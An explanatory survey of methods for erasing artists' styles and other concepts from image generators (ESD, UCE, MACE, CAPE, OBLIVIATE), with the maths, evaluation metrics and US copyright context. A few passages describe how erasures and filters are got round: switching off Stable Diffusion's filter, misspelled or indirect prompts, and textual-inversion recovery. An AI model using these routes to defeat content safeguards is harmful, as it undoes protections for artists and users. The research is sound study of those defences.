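# Can abstract properties such as style or tone be cleanly removed from generative models?

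## What would it mean to remove a style cleanly?

A generative model is a program that produces new pictures, text or sound after training on many existing examples. Training gives it many abilities that its developers did not individually choose, and some are unwelcome. A model may draw nude bodies, reproduce a celebrity's face, imitate a living illustrator or flatter its user. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove an ability from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For image models, they call this concept erasure, which means changing a trained model or its generation process so that it stops producing a chosen concept.

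Some targets of erasure are discrete concepts, such as a dog or a particular person's face, which have fairly clear limits and are either present in an output or absent. Others are diffuse properties, such as a painter's style, a novelist's voice or a habit of flattery. These can appear in almost any output and do not occupy a distinct part of it, so it is much less obvious what removing them would consist of.

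### How the models produce pictures and text

Most of the evidence on erasure comes from diffusion models, a family of image generators that includes the openly released Stable Diffusion. During training, the program adds random noise to a huge number of captioned images, at every level from faint grain to pure static, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts a portion of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this a few dozen times until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a separate decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

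The prompt comes in through a text encoder, which converts the words into lists of numbers (embeddings). Layers called cross-attention feed these numbers into the denoising network at each step. The network also makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program combines them:

guided prediction = ε(z, t) + α × [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)]

Here z is the noisy latent, t the step, c the prompt and ε the predicted noise. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and α, a number above 1, amplifies it. The model can also draw things the prompt doesn't name. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while other layers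 contributed in both cases.

A language model produces text by a different loop. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An author's voice appears as small shifts in these probabilities across hundreds of choices, not as a token of its own.

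In both kinds of model, the weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learns during training and that stay fixed afterwards. Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes for each input. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short and on a small set of examples, that changes the weights. Where a developer intervenes matters a good deal once the weights are public. The first Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but Gandikota and colleagues point out that users who had the code could easily switch it off.

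### A dog in the style of Van Gogh

In an image generated from the prompt "a dog in the style of Van Gogh", the dog fills one region. An editor could outline the dog, paint over it and keep the background, and two viewers would rarely disagree about whether the dog was still there.

In a picture of a dog in a field, the style is in the fur, the field and the sky all at once. When Groothaert, in *Unpacking the US Copyright Office's Third Report on Generative AI*, asked the image generator DALL-E 3 for a view of the sea in Van Gogh's style, the result resembled *The Starry Night* in its swirling skies, radiating forms of light, bold brushstrokes and bright contrasts of colour. These are particular versions of things every painting has, such as a palette and a way of handling paint. Since these can't be left out of a painting the way a dog can, removing a style always means replacing it with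 another, even if that is only the model's default look. The same is true of text, since every sentence has some rhythm and some level of formality.

Styles are also hard to specify. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, observe that a style includes mood, texture and overall coherence, which are hard to put into words, so they define their target with a reference image as well as a name. But when they collected the embeddings of many prompts that mentioned Monet's style, and of many that mentioned an airplane, a single direction accounted for most of the variation in each set. A style that affects the whole image can therefore still be represented compactly in the text encoder. This measurement doesn't show how the denoising network stores Monet's style, because it covers only the text encoder.

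### What counts as a style

Style is most conveniently defined as the recurring manner in which a work renders its content (brushwork, palette, rhythm, word choice), as distinct from what it depicts or says. In his 1975 essay "The Status of Style", the philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked a similar definition, that subject is what is said and style is how it is said. He objected that architecture, abstract painting and most music have no subject, so their style cannot be a way of saying something. He also argued that even in writing, some notable features of style are part of what is said.

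Goodman's own definition appears in his later book *Ways of Worldmaking*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), stylistic features are those features of what is said, expressed or exemplified in a work that are "characteristic of author, period, place, or school". A work exemplifies a feature when it displays it the way a tailor's swatch displays its colour. On this account, style works like a signature and helps to identify who made a work, when and where.

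The dispute affects what a developer would have to remove. Goodman's account implies that an author's habit of writing about social issues instead of battles is part of that author's style. By the same reasoning, cypresses and sunflowers are plausibly part of Van Gogh's style, and a developer who accepts this has to decide whether a model without the style may still paint sunflowers. Goodman also rejected the standard view that style depends on an artist's conscious choice among alternatives. This makes his account easier to apply to a machine's tone, which nobody need have chosen.

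Erasure research mostly assumes the narrower definition. Gandikota and colleagues counted it a success when an artist's manner disappeared but the content and structure requested in the prompt remained. This definition is workable and lets researchers measure style separately from subject, but it also means a model can pass as free of Van Gogh while still producing much of what people recognise him by.

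### Who wants styles removed, and what US law protects

The demand to remove styles comes largely from working artists and writers. Anyone can type "in the style of" and a name and get practically unlimited imitations. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, published in July 2024, collects their complaints. One anonymous artist reported that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American painter Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation. The Authors Guild described writers who found imitations of their work on sale. Commenters argued that imitation used to do less harm because it took people time and labour.

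Developers have their own reasons to remove a style, including avoiding lawsuits and keeping artists' goodwill. By mid-2024, OpenAI had designed DALL-E 3 to decline requests for a living artist's style, and Microsoft let living artists ask for limits on images associated with their names. These are guardrails around a model, and the model's weights may be just as capable of producing the style as before.

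US copyright law does not protect artistic style as a separate element of a work. The statute excludes ideas, procedures and concepts from protection, and courts have treated style as an idea. The Copyright Office adds that, in practice, an artist's style is usually hard to define apart from a particular work. Engineers who try to erase a style from a model face much the same problem. However, an output that imitates a style may also copy protected elements of a specific picture, and the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that some of what people call style is sometimes copyrightable. Other laws may also cover imitation, including those against passing off and unfair competition and, where a style is closely identified with a performer, the right of publicity. Given these other protections, the Office recommended against protecting style in a proposed federal law on digital replicas, but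 said it might revisit the question if they proved inadequate.

Style can still affect a copyright case indirectly. Training involves copying whole works, and developers defend the copying as fair use, which depends partly on whether it harms the market for the originals. The U.S. Copyright Office says in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025) that stylistic imitation can cause such harm even when no output closely resembles any one work. The Office's opinion does not bind courts, and controlling case law has not clearly adopted the theory, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026).

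The courts have been slow to settle any of this. Visual artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and Runway is now also a defendant. The next major hearing is scheduled for 29 September 2027, and no trial date has been set, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), a notice on a site that tracks such cases. Meanwhile, defendants are using the lack of legal protection for style in their defense. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 car photographs. They argued, among other things, that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

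So copyright does not require a developer to remove a style as such. People who want a style removed have other reasons, and those reasons affect which kind of removal would satisfy them.

### Five tests of clean removal

Papers on erasure use the word for several different achievements. Five tests separate them.

1. The style is gone when a prompt names it. After erasure, "a dog in the style of Van Gogh" (an explicit prompt) should yield a dog in some other manner. This is a low bar, because a filter that deletes the name from the prompt would clear it.

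2. The style is gone when a prompt describes it or points to it without the name (an implicit prompt). Chen and colleagues show earlier erasure methods failing here: with "Van Gogh" blocked, the prompts "Vincent Gogh" and "Starry Night" still brought the manner back.

3. Neighbouring properties survive. The model should still paint like Monet, and it should still paint dogs. Unwanted change to such things is collateral damage, and one likely cause is entanglement, where two properties share internal representations so that changing one changes the other. In one variant of their method, Gandikota and colleagues altered the layers outside cross-attention, and aspects of Van Gogh's style disappeared from many other artists' styles too.

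4. Nobody can recover the style cheaply. A model may merely suppress a style, so that it stops appearing in ordinary outputs while the ability to produce it remains. One way to check is textual inversion, a search for an artificial word whose embedding makes the model reproduce a set of sample images. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, built a set of such probes to tell models that avoid a concept from models that have lost it.

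5. The model behaves like a retain-only model, meaning one trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted data.

The recovery test needs a baseline, because with enough examples and computing time a person can probably teach almost any painter's style to a capable image model, including one that has never encountered it. Recovery is informative only when it takes clearly less training than teaching the style to such a model. If ten minutes of fine-tuning restores Van Gogh's style to an edited model, but ten minutes also teaches it to a model that never saw his work, the result is little evidence of what the erasure left behind.

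The retain-only standard supplies that reference point. It comes from machine unlearning, the effort to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In principle it covers the other tests, or at least defines a fair result on them, but it is hard to apply to styles. Gandikota and colleagues observe that unlearning methods assume an identifiable set of training items, whereas a model may have picked up a style from a large and unknown part of its data. For Van Gogh, that could include posters, book covers and other people's homages, many without his name in the caption.

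The other obstacle is the amount of computation that retraining requires. Stability AI retrained once on data filtered to exclude explicit images, for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the training took 150,000 hours of processor time. Gandikota and colleagues then tested the model on 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images. The older version 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and the retrained model produced 417. Filtering the training data therefore did not fully remove the property. The filter may have missed some explicit images, or the model may have combined features of the remaining images to produce nudity, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

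The tests can therefore give conflicting results. A model trained without any Van Gogh, if asked for a swirling night sky in thick paint, would probably still produce one by drawing on other painters. An edited model that returned a flat photograph for the same request would do better on the description test and worse on the retain-only test. An illustrator who is losing commissions to imitations will care most about what happens when customers type the illustrator's name or describe the look. A company that publishes its weights will worry more about whether others can easily recover the style, because it cannot take the weights back.

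### Should Munch go too?

Lu and colleagues raise a harder question in discussing the limits of their study: if a developer erases Van Gogh's style, should the model also lose some of its ability to paint like Edvard Munch? They add that perhaps erasing Van Gogh should weaken Munch, but not the reverse. Munch was ten years younger and painted *The Scream* four years after *The Starry Night*, so any influence would have run mainly from Van Gogh to Munch.

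The answer depends on which alternative history the developer has in mind. Under the retain-only standard, the model should behave as if it had been trained without Van Gogh's pictures but with Munch's. It should still paint like Munch, though perhaps a little less well because it would have fewer related examples. If removing one painter affected the other more than the reverse, the difference would come from how many pictures each contributed and how much those pictures overlap, not from who influenced whom. The developer could instead imagine that Van Gogh never painted. Munch might then have painted differently, and a faithful erasure would change his style too, but no dataset records what those paintings would have looked like, so only the retain-only standard can be tested.

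If a model that has had Van Gogh's style removed keeps Munch's intact, it also keeps long curving strokes and skies that seem to move. A patient user could ask for Munch with brighter yellows and thicker paint and get some way back towards Van Gogh. Objects can be approximated in a similar way, since a small wolf with floppy ears is not far from a dog, but most viewers could still say whether the result was a dog. There is no agreed point at which imitation of a style begins, so preserving neighbouring styles limits how completely the target style can disappear. Lu and colleagues judged in 2025 that no existing method offered this kind of control over where an erasure stops, and found that methods that erased a concept more thoroughly tended to do more harm to related ones.

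## How do current methods take an artist's style out of an image model?

Most erasure methods start from a short text, usually the artist's name, because nobody has a complete list of the pictures from which the model learned the style. Some methods change the model's weights, either by further training or by solving an equation. Others leave the weights alone and intervene during image generation. This choice strongly affects which of the five tests a method could pass.

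### Training a model against its own guidance

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a baseline in much of the later research. ESD needs no pictures by the artist because the original model already computes how the words "Van Gogh" change a picture (the bracketed term in the guidance formula). ESD trains a copy of the model to make the opposite change.

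The derivation begins with probabilities. The edited model should produce an image x with probability

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here c is the concept, P_old(c | x) is how probable the original model makes the label "Van Gogh" given the image, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The more an image looks like a Van Gogh, the more its probability falls relative to other images. A diffusion model doesn't store these probabilities, but its noise predictions indicate which small changes would make a noisy picture more probable. By applying Bayes' rule and taking the gradient of the logarithm, Gandikota and colleagues turned the statement into a target for the noise prediction:

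ε_new(z, c, t) ← ε_old(z, t) − η × [ε_old(z, c, t) − ε_old(z, t)]

The left side is the edited copy's prediction when the prompt is the artist's name. The first term on the right is the original model's prediction with no prompt, and the bracket is what the name adds to it. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of the bracket, whereas ESD subtracts a multiple of it. With η = 1, the copy learns to shift its prediction as far away from Van Gogh as the name shifted the original model's prediction towards him. The program still applies guidance when someone uses the copy, which multiplies this shift by α if the no-prompt prediction hasn't changed.

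In each training step, the copy partly denoises an image from the prompt "Van Gogh", the frozen original makes its two predictions for that image, and the optimiser adjusts the copy slightly towards the target. ESD repeats this step 1,000 times, using one image each time. For styles, Gandikota and colleagues adjust only the cross-attention weights, a variant called ESD-x. They recommend ESD-u, the variant that removed some of Van Gogh's style from images in other painters' styles, for concepts such as nudity that should disappear whatever the prompt. Raising η makes the erasure more thorough and does more damage. In their nudity experiments, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%.

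They also checked whether people could see the difference. The targets were the artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and the manga series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen participants looked at five real works and a sixth image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Each participant gave about 170 responses.

| Sixth image | Average rating |
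|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Stable Diffusion's imitation | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Imitation prompt, with the artist's name as a negative prompt | 2.22 |
| Imitation prompt, with Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.00 |
| Imitation prompt, after ESD-x | 1.12 |

Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion both steer generation without changing the model's weights. A negative prompt does this by replacing the empty prompt in the guidance formula.

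The scale is imprecise, since participants were unsure even about the real works, but 1.12 is close to the lowest possible score. This is good evidence on the first test, where the prompt names the artist, but almost no evidence on the second, because every imitation prompt used the name ("Art by [artist]" and so on). The score is also far below the 3.16 for similar human artists, so a customer who asks the edited model for McKernan's style apparently doesn't get work like a comparable illustrator's. A model trained without McKernan's work might also produce something generic when given the name, but the study didn't include one for comparison.

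### Solving for new weights directly

Fine-tuning is awkward for a long list of artists. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues found in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) that ESD tended to damage the model more when they erased artists one after another. Their method, UCE, replaces the training with a formula.

The formula acts on cross-attention. A cross-attention layer multiplies each word's embedding c by two matrices, which gives a key (W_k c) and a value (W_v c). Each patch of the half-finished picture supplies a third vector, the query. The layer compares queries with keys to work out how much each patch should draw on each word, and then mixes in the words' values in those proportions. Roughly speaking, keys govern where a word acts and values govern what it contributes. UCE rewrites these two matrices and nothing else, by choosing the W that minimises

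Σ over E of ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

E is the list of concepts to erase, and each c_i* is a substitute. For an artist the substitute is a bland word such as "art", so the first sum is small when "Kelly McKernan" produces nearly the same keys and values as "art" used to. P is the list of concepts to preserve, and the second sum is small when their keys and values have barely moved. This is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

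W = (Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

Applying UCE takes less than a minute. In the largest test, the researchers took 1,000 artists, erased some and put the rest on the preserve list. They then used CLIP, a separate network that compares images with text, to score how well the model's pictures matched ordinary captions. The unedited model scored 31.3, the model with 100 artists erased scored 30.1, and the model with 500 erased scored 21.1, with image quality collapsing too. UCE also disturbed the styles of artists on neither list, though less than the fine-tuning methods did.

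### A toy example of weight editing

The reason is easy to see with small numbers. The following is an illustration, and all of its "artists" are invented.

Suppose each artist's embedding has two coordinates and W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The artist to erase is e = (1, 0), and a second, similar artist is m = (0.8, 0.6). The smallest change to W that sends e to zero also sets the first coordinate of every other vector to zero, so m becomes (0, 0.6) and loses 64% of its squared length.

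Now put m on the preserve list. W has to send e to zero and m to itself, and only one matrix does both:

first row: (0, 4/3)
second row: (0, 1)

This reproduces m exactly, but it also changes a third artist whom nobody listed, u = (0.6, −0.8). The new matrix sends u to about (−1.07, −0.8), so the first coordinate changes sign and grows in magnitude. The cruder edit sent u to (0, −0.8), so protecting m increased the shift in u from 0.6 to about 1.67.

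Once m is fixed, W can change only in how it treats the direction perpendicular to m, which is where u lies in this example. The closer the protected artist is to the erased one, the further u shifts. If m were (0.96, 0.28) instead, u would shift by about 3.3, twice as far. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, which leaves more room for the edit, so the damage to any one unlisted artist is probably milder. But protecting the listed neighbours does not protect the rest, and there are many more artists than anyone is likely to list (the UCE paper cites a count of over 1,800 styles that diffusion models can mimic).

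Even listed artists are not safe in practice, because with a long list no W can satisfy every requirement exactly, and the least-squares solution spreads the error across them. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the harm. A listed artist shifts by at least λ times as much as the erased one, where λ measures how far the two overlap after a rescaling that accounts for everything on the lists. The paper's method requires the edit to have exactly zero effect on listed concepts, then erases as well as possible within that constraint. It also computes the substitute from a set of safe concepts, whereas UCE uses a hand-picked word. In the toy example, with zero as the substitute, the formula gives the same matrix as before, with m exact and u displaced. The method therefore improves protection for listed artists but doesn't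 remove the problem for the others.

*HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to protect general knowledge as a whole. It collects embeddings that represent what the model should keep, finds the directions in which they hardly vary, and confines the edit to those directions. Each layer gets its own threshold, because shallow layers handle textures and edges while deeper ones handle particular concepts. HOSE targeted pornography and violence. It reduced harmful images by 80% compared with the unedited model, but somewhat lowered image quality. I would be cautious about extending this result to styles, because HOSE aims to preserve fine detail, and a painter's brushwork is largely fine detail.

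### Erasing a hundred concepts at once

Another weakness of editing the name alone is that the text encoder mixes information between words, so every word in "a photo of a puppy" carries some information about the puppy. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy.

MACE (mass concept erasure) therefore begins with the words around the target. It uses a least-squares edit, much like UCE's, to give them the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had contained a generic word instead of the target, such as "sky" instead of "airplane".

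MACE next targets the name itself by training a LoRA for each concept, a pair of thin matrices whose product adds a small correction to a large weight matrix. The original model draws eight pictures of the target, a segmentation program outlines the target in each, and training then reduces the attention between the outlined region and the target's name. This makes sense for an object such as a dog, but a style has no outline, so the natural region for Van Gogh is the entire canvas, and the step presumably loses most of its precision.

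MACE concentrates this training on the later, less noisy stages of generation. The early stages set a rough composition that many prompts share, so changing them to erase Bill Clinton could also affect images of other celebrities named Bill. The researchers report that the gain is small when the names on the list don't overlap, which will often be true of painters' names.

The last step is to combine the LoRAs. A weighted sum makes them interfere with one another, so MACE records what each LoRA does to its own concept, then solves one more least-squares problem to find a single matrix that reproduces all of these effects and leaves a sample of general text alone. Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts this way and report better results than earlier methods on objects, celebrities, explicit content and artistic styles. However, MACE needs a separate training run for every concept. *Concept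 Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says this takes a lot of computation, and adds that MACE depends on diffusion schedules, so it can't be used on models that generate pictures in other ways.

### Training in reverse

ESD, UCE and MACE all work through the artist's name. Two blunter methods act on the model's ability to produce the pictures.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the model's weights to raise its error on images of the unwanted concept, instead of lowering it. This makes the model less and less likely to generate anything like those images. The objective has no stopping point and doesn't specify what the model should generate instead.

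Task vectors reach a similar end by a detour. The developer first fine-tunes the model to be better at Van Gogh, then subtracts the change that this made:

θ_new = θ_old − α (θ_tuned − θ_old)

θ stands for all the weights of the denoising network, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the change to subtract. The bracket is the task vector. The hope is that if a step in one direction improves the model's Van Goghs, a step in the opposite direction will spoil them. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, proposed this because name-based methods often block only a small neighbourhood of prompts around the one used in training. The subtraction doesn't depend on any particular prompt.

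Task-vector subtraction and gradient ascent damage unrelated concepts more than UCE and ESD-x do. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tested this by prompting edited models for concepts unrelated to the erased one and checking the images with a classifier. The classifier recognised the right concept in 75% of images after UCE and 71% after ESD-x, compared with 60% after task-vector subtraction and 52% after gradient ascent. These are averages over ten objects and only three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol), so they describe the methods in general better than they describe style removal.

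### Steering away from a style or making it improbable

Lu and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing avoidance from destruction. In avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model may still be able to produce it. In destruction, the model becomes unlikely to produce images of the concept, whatever the input. They classify UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance and gradient ascent as destruction, partly based on how easily the concept comes back in recovery tests.

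The distinction also predicts what a user gets in place of the erased concept. After avoidance, "Van Gogh" should act like an empty prompt and produce varied pictures. After destruction, the prompt still steers the model towards the old region, so the model should produce the nearest thing it can still draw, perhaps another painter of the same period. Lu and colleagues tracked the outputs as they made each erasure stronger and found roughly this pattern. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to converge on a consistent substitute, while ESD's outputs were more varied. They note that a consistent substitute doesn't prove destruction, because an avoiding model can also produce one. UCE practically guarantees a consistent substitute, since it maps every erased artist to "art".

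The avoidance label seems right to me for ESD, or at least for ESD-x, although its derivation suggests destruction because it starts from a formula that lowers the probability of Van Gogh-like images. Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD as removing the concept from the weights, so that users couldn't get around it even with full access. But the training target constrains only the prediction made when c is the prompt. It doesn't require the prediction to change when there is no prompt, or when the prompt is "swirling night sky in thick paint".

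Some methods don't fit neatly into either category. A model edited by subtracting a task vector resists searches for a prompt that brings the concept back, yet it could still fill in a masked part of *The Starry Night* recognisably. Lu and colleagues report similarly mixed behaviour for MACE. I would treat the two categories as the ends of a scale and measure where each method falls on it.

### Suppressing the style while the picture forms

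If most edits only make a model avoid a style without removing it, a developer who controls the servers may as well leave the weights unchanged. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) argues for this approach to artists' styles because it found that erasing a style has effects spread across more of the network than erasing an object or a celebrity. Its method, CAPE, estimates which internal directions carry the style and weakens them during generation.

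It finds the directions by comparing three prompts:

- The anchor has the requested content in the protected style, such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh".
- The positive has the same style with other content, such as "a bridge in the style of Van Gogh".
- The negative has the same content in another style, such as "a dog in the style of Monet".

CAPE runs all three through the model and collects the activations for each patch of the picture. What the anchor and the positive share should be mostly style, and what the anchor and the negative share should be mostly content. It then looks for directions u that make this ratio large:

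uᵀ(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u / uᵀ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA)u

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how two sets of activations vary together (A for anchor, P for positive, N for negative). The numerator rewards directions along which anchor and positive vary together. In the denominator, Σ_AA stops a direction from winning just because the anchor varies a lot along it, and the term with λ penalises directions that anchor and negative share. Setting the derivative to zero gives a generalised eigenvalue problem,

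(Σ_AP Σ_PA)u = ρ(Σ_AA + λ Σ_AN Σ_NA + εI)u

where ρ is the value of the ratio and εI is a small correction for numerical stability. Standard software solves this directly. CAPE keeps the 15 directions with the largest ρ.

During generation it works on the self-attention layers, where patches of the picture exchange information with one another and the keys and values come from the picture, not the prompt. For each patch i, CAPE subtracts part of the key that lies along the style directions, and does the same to the value:

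K_i′ = K_i − γ_i × (projection of K_i onto the style directions)

The strength γ_i ranges from 0.6 to 1.8 and is higher for patches that respond more strongly to the style, such as a swirling sky. At γ_i = 1, the subtraction removes the style component completely. At 1.8, it reverses the component and leaves it at 80% of its original size, so CAPE pushes the most Van Gogh-like patches past neutral, much as ESD does. CAPE leaves the queries unchanged because changing them disturbed the layout more.

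Zhang and colleagues tested CAPE on seven artists, with three prompts and five random seeds for each. The best method depended on the measure. CAPE changed textures and brushwork most, while MACE most reduced CLIP's rating of how well the picture matched the artist (by 4.9 points, against 4.3 for ESD-x and 3.0 for CAPE). CAPE and MACE kept the requested objects recognisable about equally well (97.5% and 97.3%), and better than ESD-x (93.4%). CAPE took 81 seconds to prepare for one target, compared with 180 for MACE and about 900 for ESD-x, and added no noticeable time per image.

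The checks on the triplets are less encouraging. On new examples, the chosen directions responded to shared content as strongly as to shared style (10.17 and 10.16 on the same scale), and swapping the positive and negative prompts barely changed the numbers. A random set of directions lowered the artist score by 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for the directions from the triplets, so disturbing the attention layers almost anywhere would have caused more than half of the drop. CAPE seems to find something related to style, but it has not isolated style from content.

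In example pictures, CAPE also weakened Van Gogh's style when the prompt described it without naming him or misspelled his name, where a prompt filter failed. A service still has to recognise a request for a protected style before it can switch the suppression on. Zhang and colleagues expect more difficulty with styles that depend on distorted figures or unusual composition. They don't claim to remove anything from the weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without CAPE.

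### Models that build pictures from tokens

Some newer image models work much like language models. They represent a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary and predict them one at a time. One such autoregressive model, Liquid, uses 1,024 tokens for a 512-by-512-pixel picture. These models don't predict noise, so ESD cannot be applied to them directly.

Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *OBLIVIATE*, adapted it by replacing the noise prediction with the scores s that the model gives to every possible next token:

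s_target = s_old(no prompt) − η × [s_old(c) − s_old(no prompt)]

OBLIVIATE draws a single picture with the concept in the prompt and computes both sets of scores for the same partial picture at every position. If the model instead drew one picture with the prompt and another without it, the two would soon have little in common, and the bracket would contain all their differences rather than just the concept. In a trial with the Coca-Cola logo, using two separate pictures ruined the model's output well before the logo disappeared. After computing the scores, OBLIVIATE trains the edited copy on all positions together. It matches the full set of probabilities at each position rather than only the most likely token, because many different tokens look nearly the same in a picture.

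For Van Gogh, the researchers generated pictures from 500 prompts and used CLIP to score how well they matched the phrase "An image in the style of Vincent van Gogh". The score fell from 24.5 to 20.5 on Liquid and from 25.7 to 21.1 on Janus-Pro. On a third model, Emu3-Gen, it fell from 27.3 to 22.9, but a simpler method lowered it further, to 21.7. The simpler method trains the model to respond to prompts containing the unwanted concept with pictures made from the same prompts without it. It is hard to say how much of Van Gogh's style remains at 20.5 without a score for pictures that never had the style.

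The wording of the target strongly affected the results. For nudity on Emu3-Gen, replacing the single word with a list of related terms cut the average detection rate from 28% to 5%. For the Coca-Cola logo, replacing the brand name with a description of white script on a red background raised detection from 4% to 91%. The comparison didn't include a painter. Style is diffuse, like nudity, so a description of the brushwork and palette might work better than the name alone, particularly against prompts that omit the name. But a description such as "swirling strokes and strong yellows" also fits other painters, so erasing it could remove some of their work too.

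## How is the removal of a style measured, and what do the scores miss?

To interpret a score for style removal, a reader needs to know what the measure responds to and what a model that had never learned the style would score. Many studies don't report that baseline score. Measures can also disagree about the same artist and erasure method, with one indicating that the style is gone and another that nothing has changed.

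### Comparing images by their features

CLIP turns an image and a phrase into two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100. A lower score between an image and the artist's name suggests a weaker style. But CLIP was trained on captioned pictures, where an artist's name appears with the artist's favourite subjects as well as the brushwork, so an ordinary photograph of sunflowers may match "Van Gogh" better than a photograph of a car does. The name must also appear often enough in the training data for CLIP to link it to a look, which is less likely for a working illustrator.

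LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images without using text. It passes both through an image-recognition network and adds up the weighted differences between their activations, so identical images score 0. The edited model's picture can be compared with a real work by the artist, or with the picture that the unedited model makes from the same prompt and starting noise. Either way, a large distance means only that the pictures differ. If a dog in the picture moves to the left or turns into a cat, LPIPS rises even when the brushwork stays the same. The measure is more useful for styles that the model should keep, because those pictures should hardly change.

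Gram-matrix distance comes from neural style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the manner of a painting. An image network has many feature channels, each of which responds to something like an edge, a colour or a texture. The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

G_ij = Σ_p F_ip F_jp

The style of an image can be represented by its Gram matrix G, with entries G_ij = Σ_p F_ip F_jp, where F_ip is the response of channel i at position p. The distance between two images is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of their matrices. Because each entry sums over all positions, rearranging the positions leaves G unchanged, so the distance reflects texture and colour but is a weak measure of composition. Subjects with their own texture, such as grass or fur, also change the distance even when the style stays the same.

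Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD) is trained on art to give similar vectors to images that share a style label and different vectors to the rest. The cosine between two vectors is the style score. *StyleDecoupler* (Jia, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) tested how well CSD works on unfamiliar art by using each picture to search a collection and checking whether the nearest match had the right label. On WikiArt, a mostly Western collection, CSD succeeded 63.1% of the time and plain CLIP 58.4%. On a broader collection built for the paper, CLIP did better, at 66.8% to CSD's 60.2%. On Chinese art, CSD succeeded only 37.8% of the time. A low CSD score is therefore weaker evidence of removal when the erased artist's work is unlike the art that CSD was trained on.

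### Erasing a hundred artists and keeping a hundred

General damage from the edit can also lower any of these scores, so a test needs artists whom the edit was supposed to leave alone. In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 100 artists to erase and 100 to keep, using the prompt "Image in the style of" followed by the artist's name. They took most of the figures for earlier methods from the MACE paper. Their overall score is the average CLIP similarity for kept artists minus the average for erased artists, so higher is better.

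| Method | Erased artists | Kept artists | Kept minus erased | Ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 29.63 | 28.90 | −0.73 | 31.34 |
| AC | 29.26 | 28.54 | −0.72 | 31.29 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 | 27.76 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 0.32 | 29.52 |
| UCE | 21.35 | 26.32 | 4.97 | 19.17 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 | 29.51 |
| Semantic Surgery | 20.75 | 28.84 | 8.09 | 31.34 |

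ESD-u damaged the kept artists almost as much as the erased ones. Compared with the unedited model, the score fell by 9.35 points to 19.55 for kept artists and by 9.97 points to 19.66 for erased artists, so the difference between kept and erased was −0.11. ESD-u would still rank first if judged only on erased artists, where it has the lowest score. Ordinary captions lost only 3.58 points, so the model could still draw, but it had largely stopped responding to artists' names, including those it was meant to keep.

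A difference near zero is also ambiguous. AC (Ablating Concepts), which fine-tunes a model to treat the target as a more general concept, scored −0.72 after erasing almost nothing, while ESD-u also scored near zero after erasing almost everything. Xiong and colleagues don't report the difference for the unedited model, but it works out at −0.73. Subtracting this from each result gives a fairer zero point, and AC then scores 0.01, ESD-u 0.62 and MACE 6.72. Even with this correction, UCE scores a respectable 5.70 although its pictures no longer matched ordinary captions.

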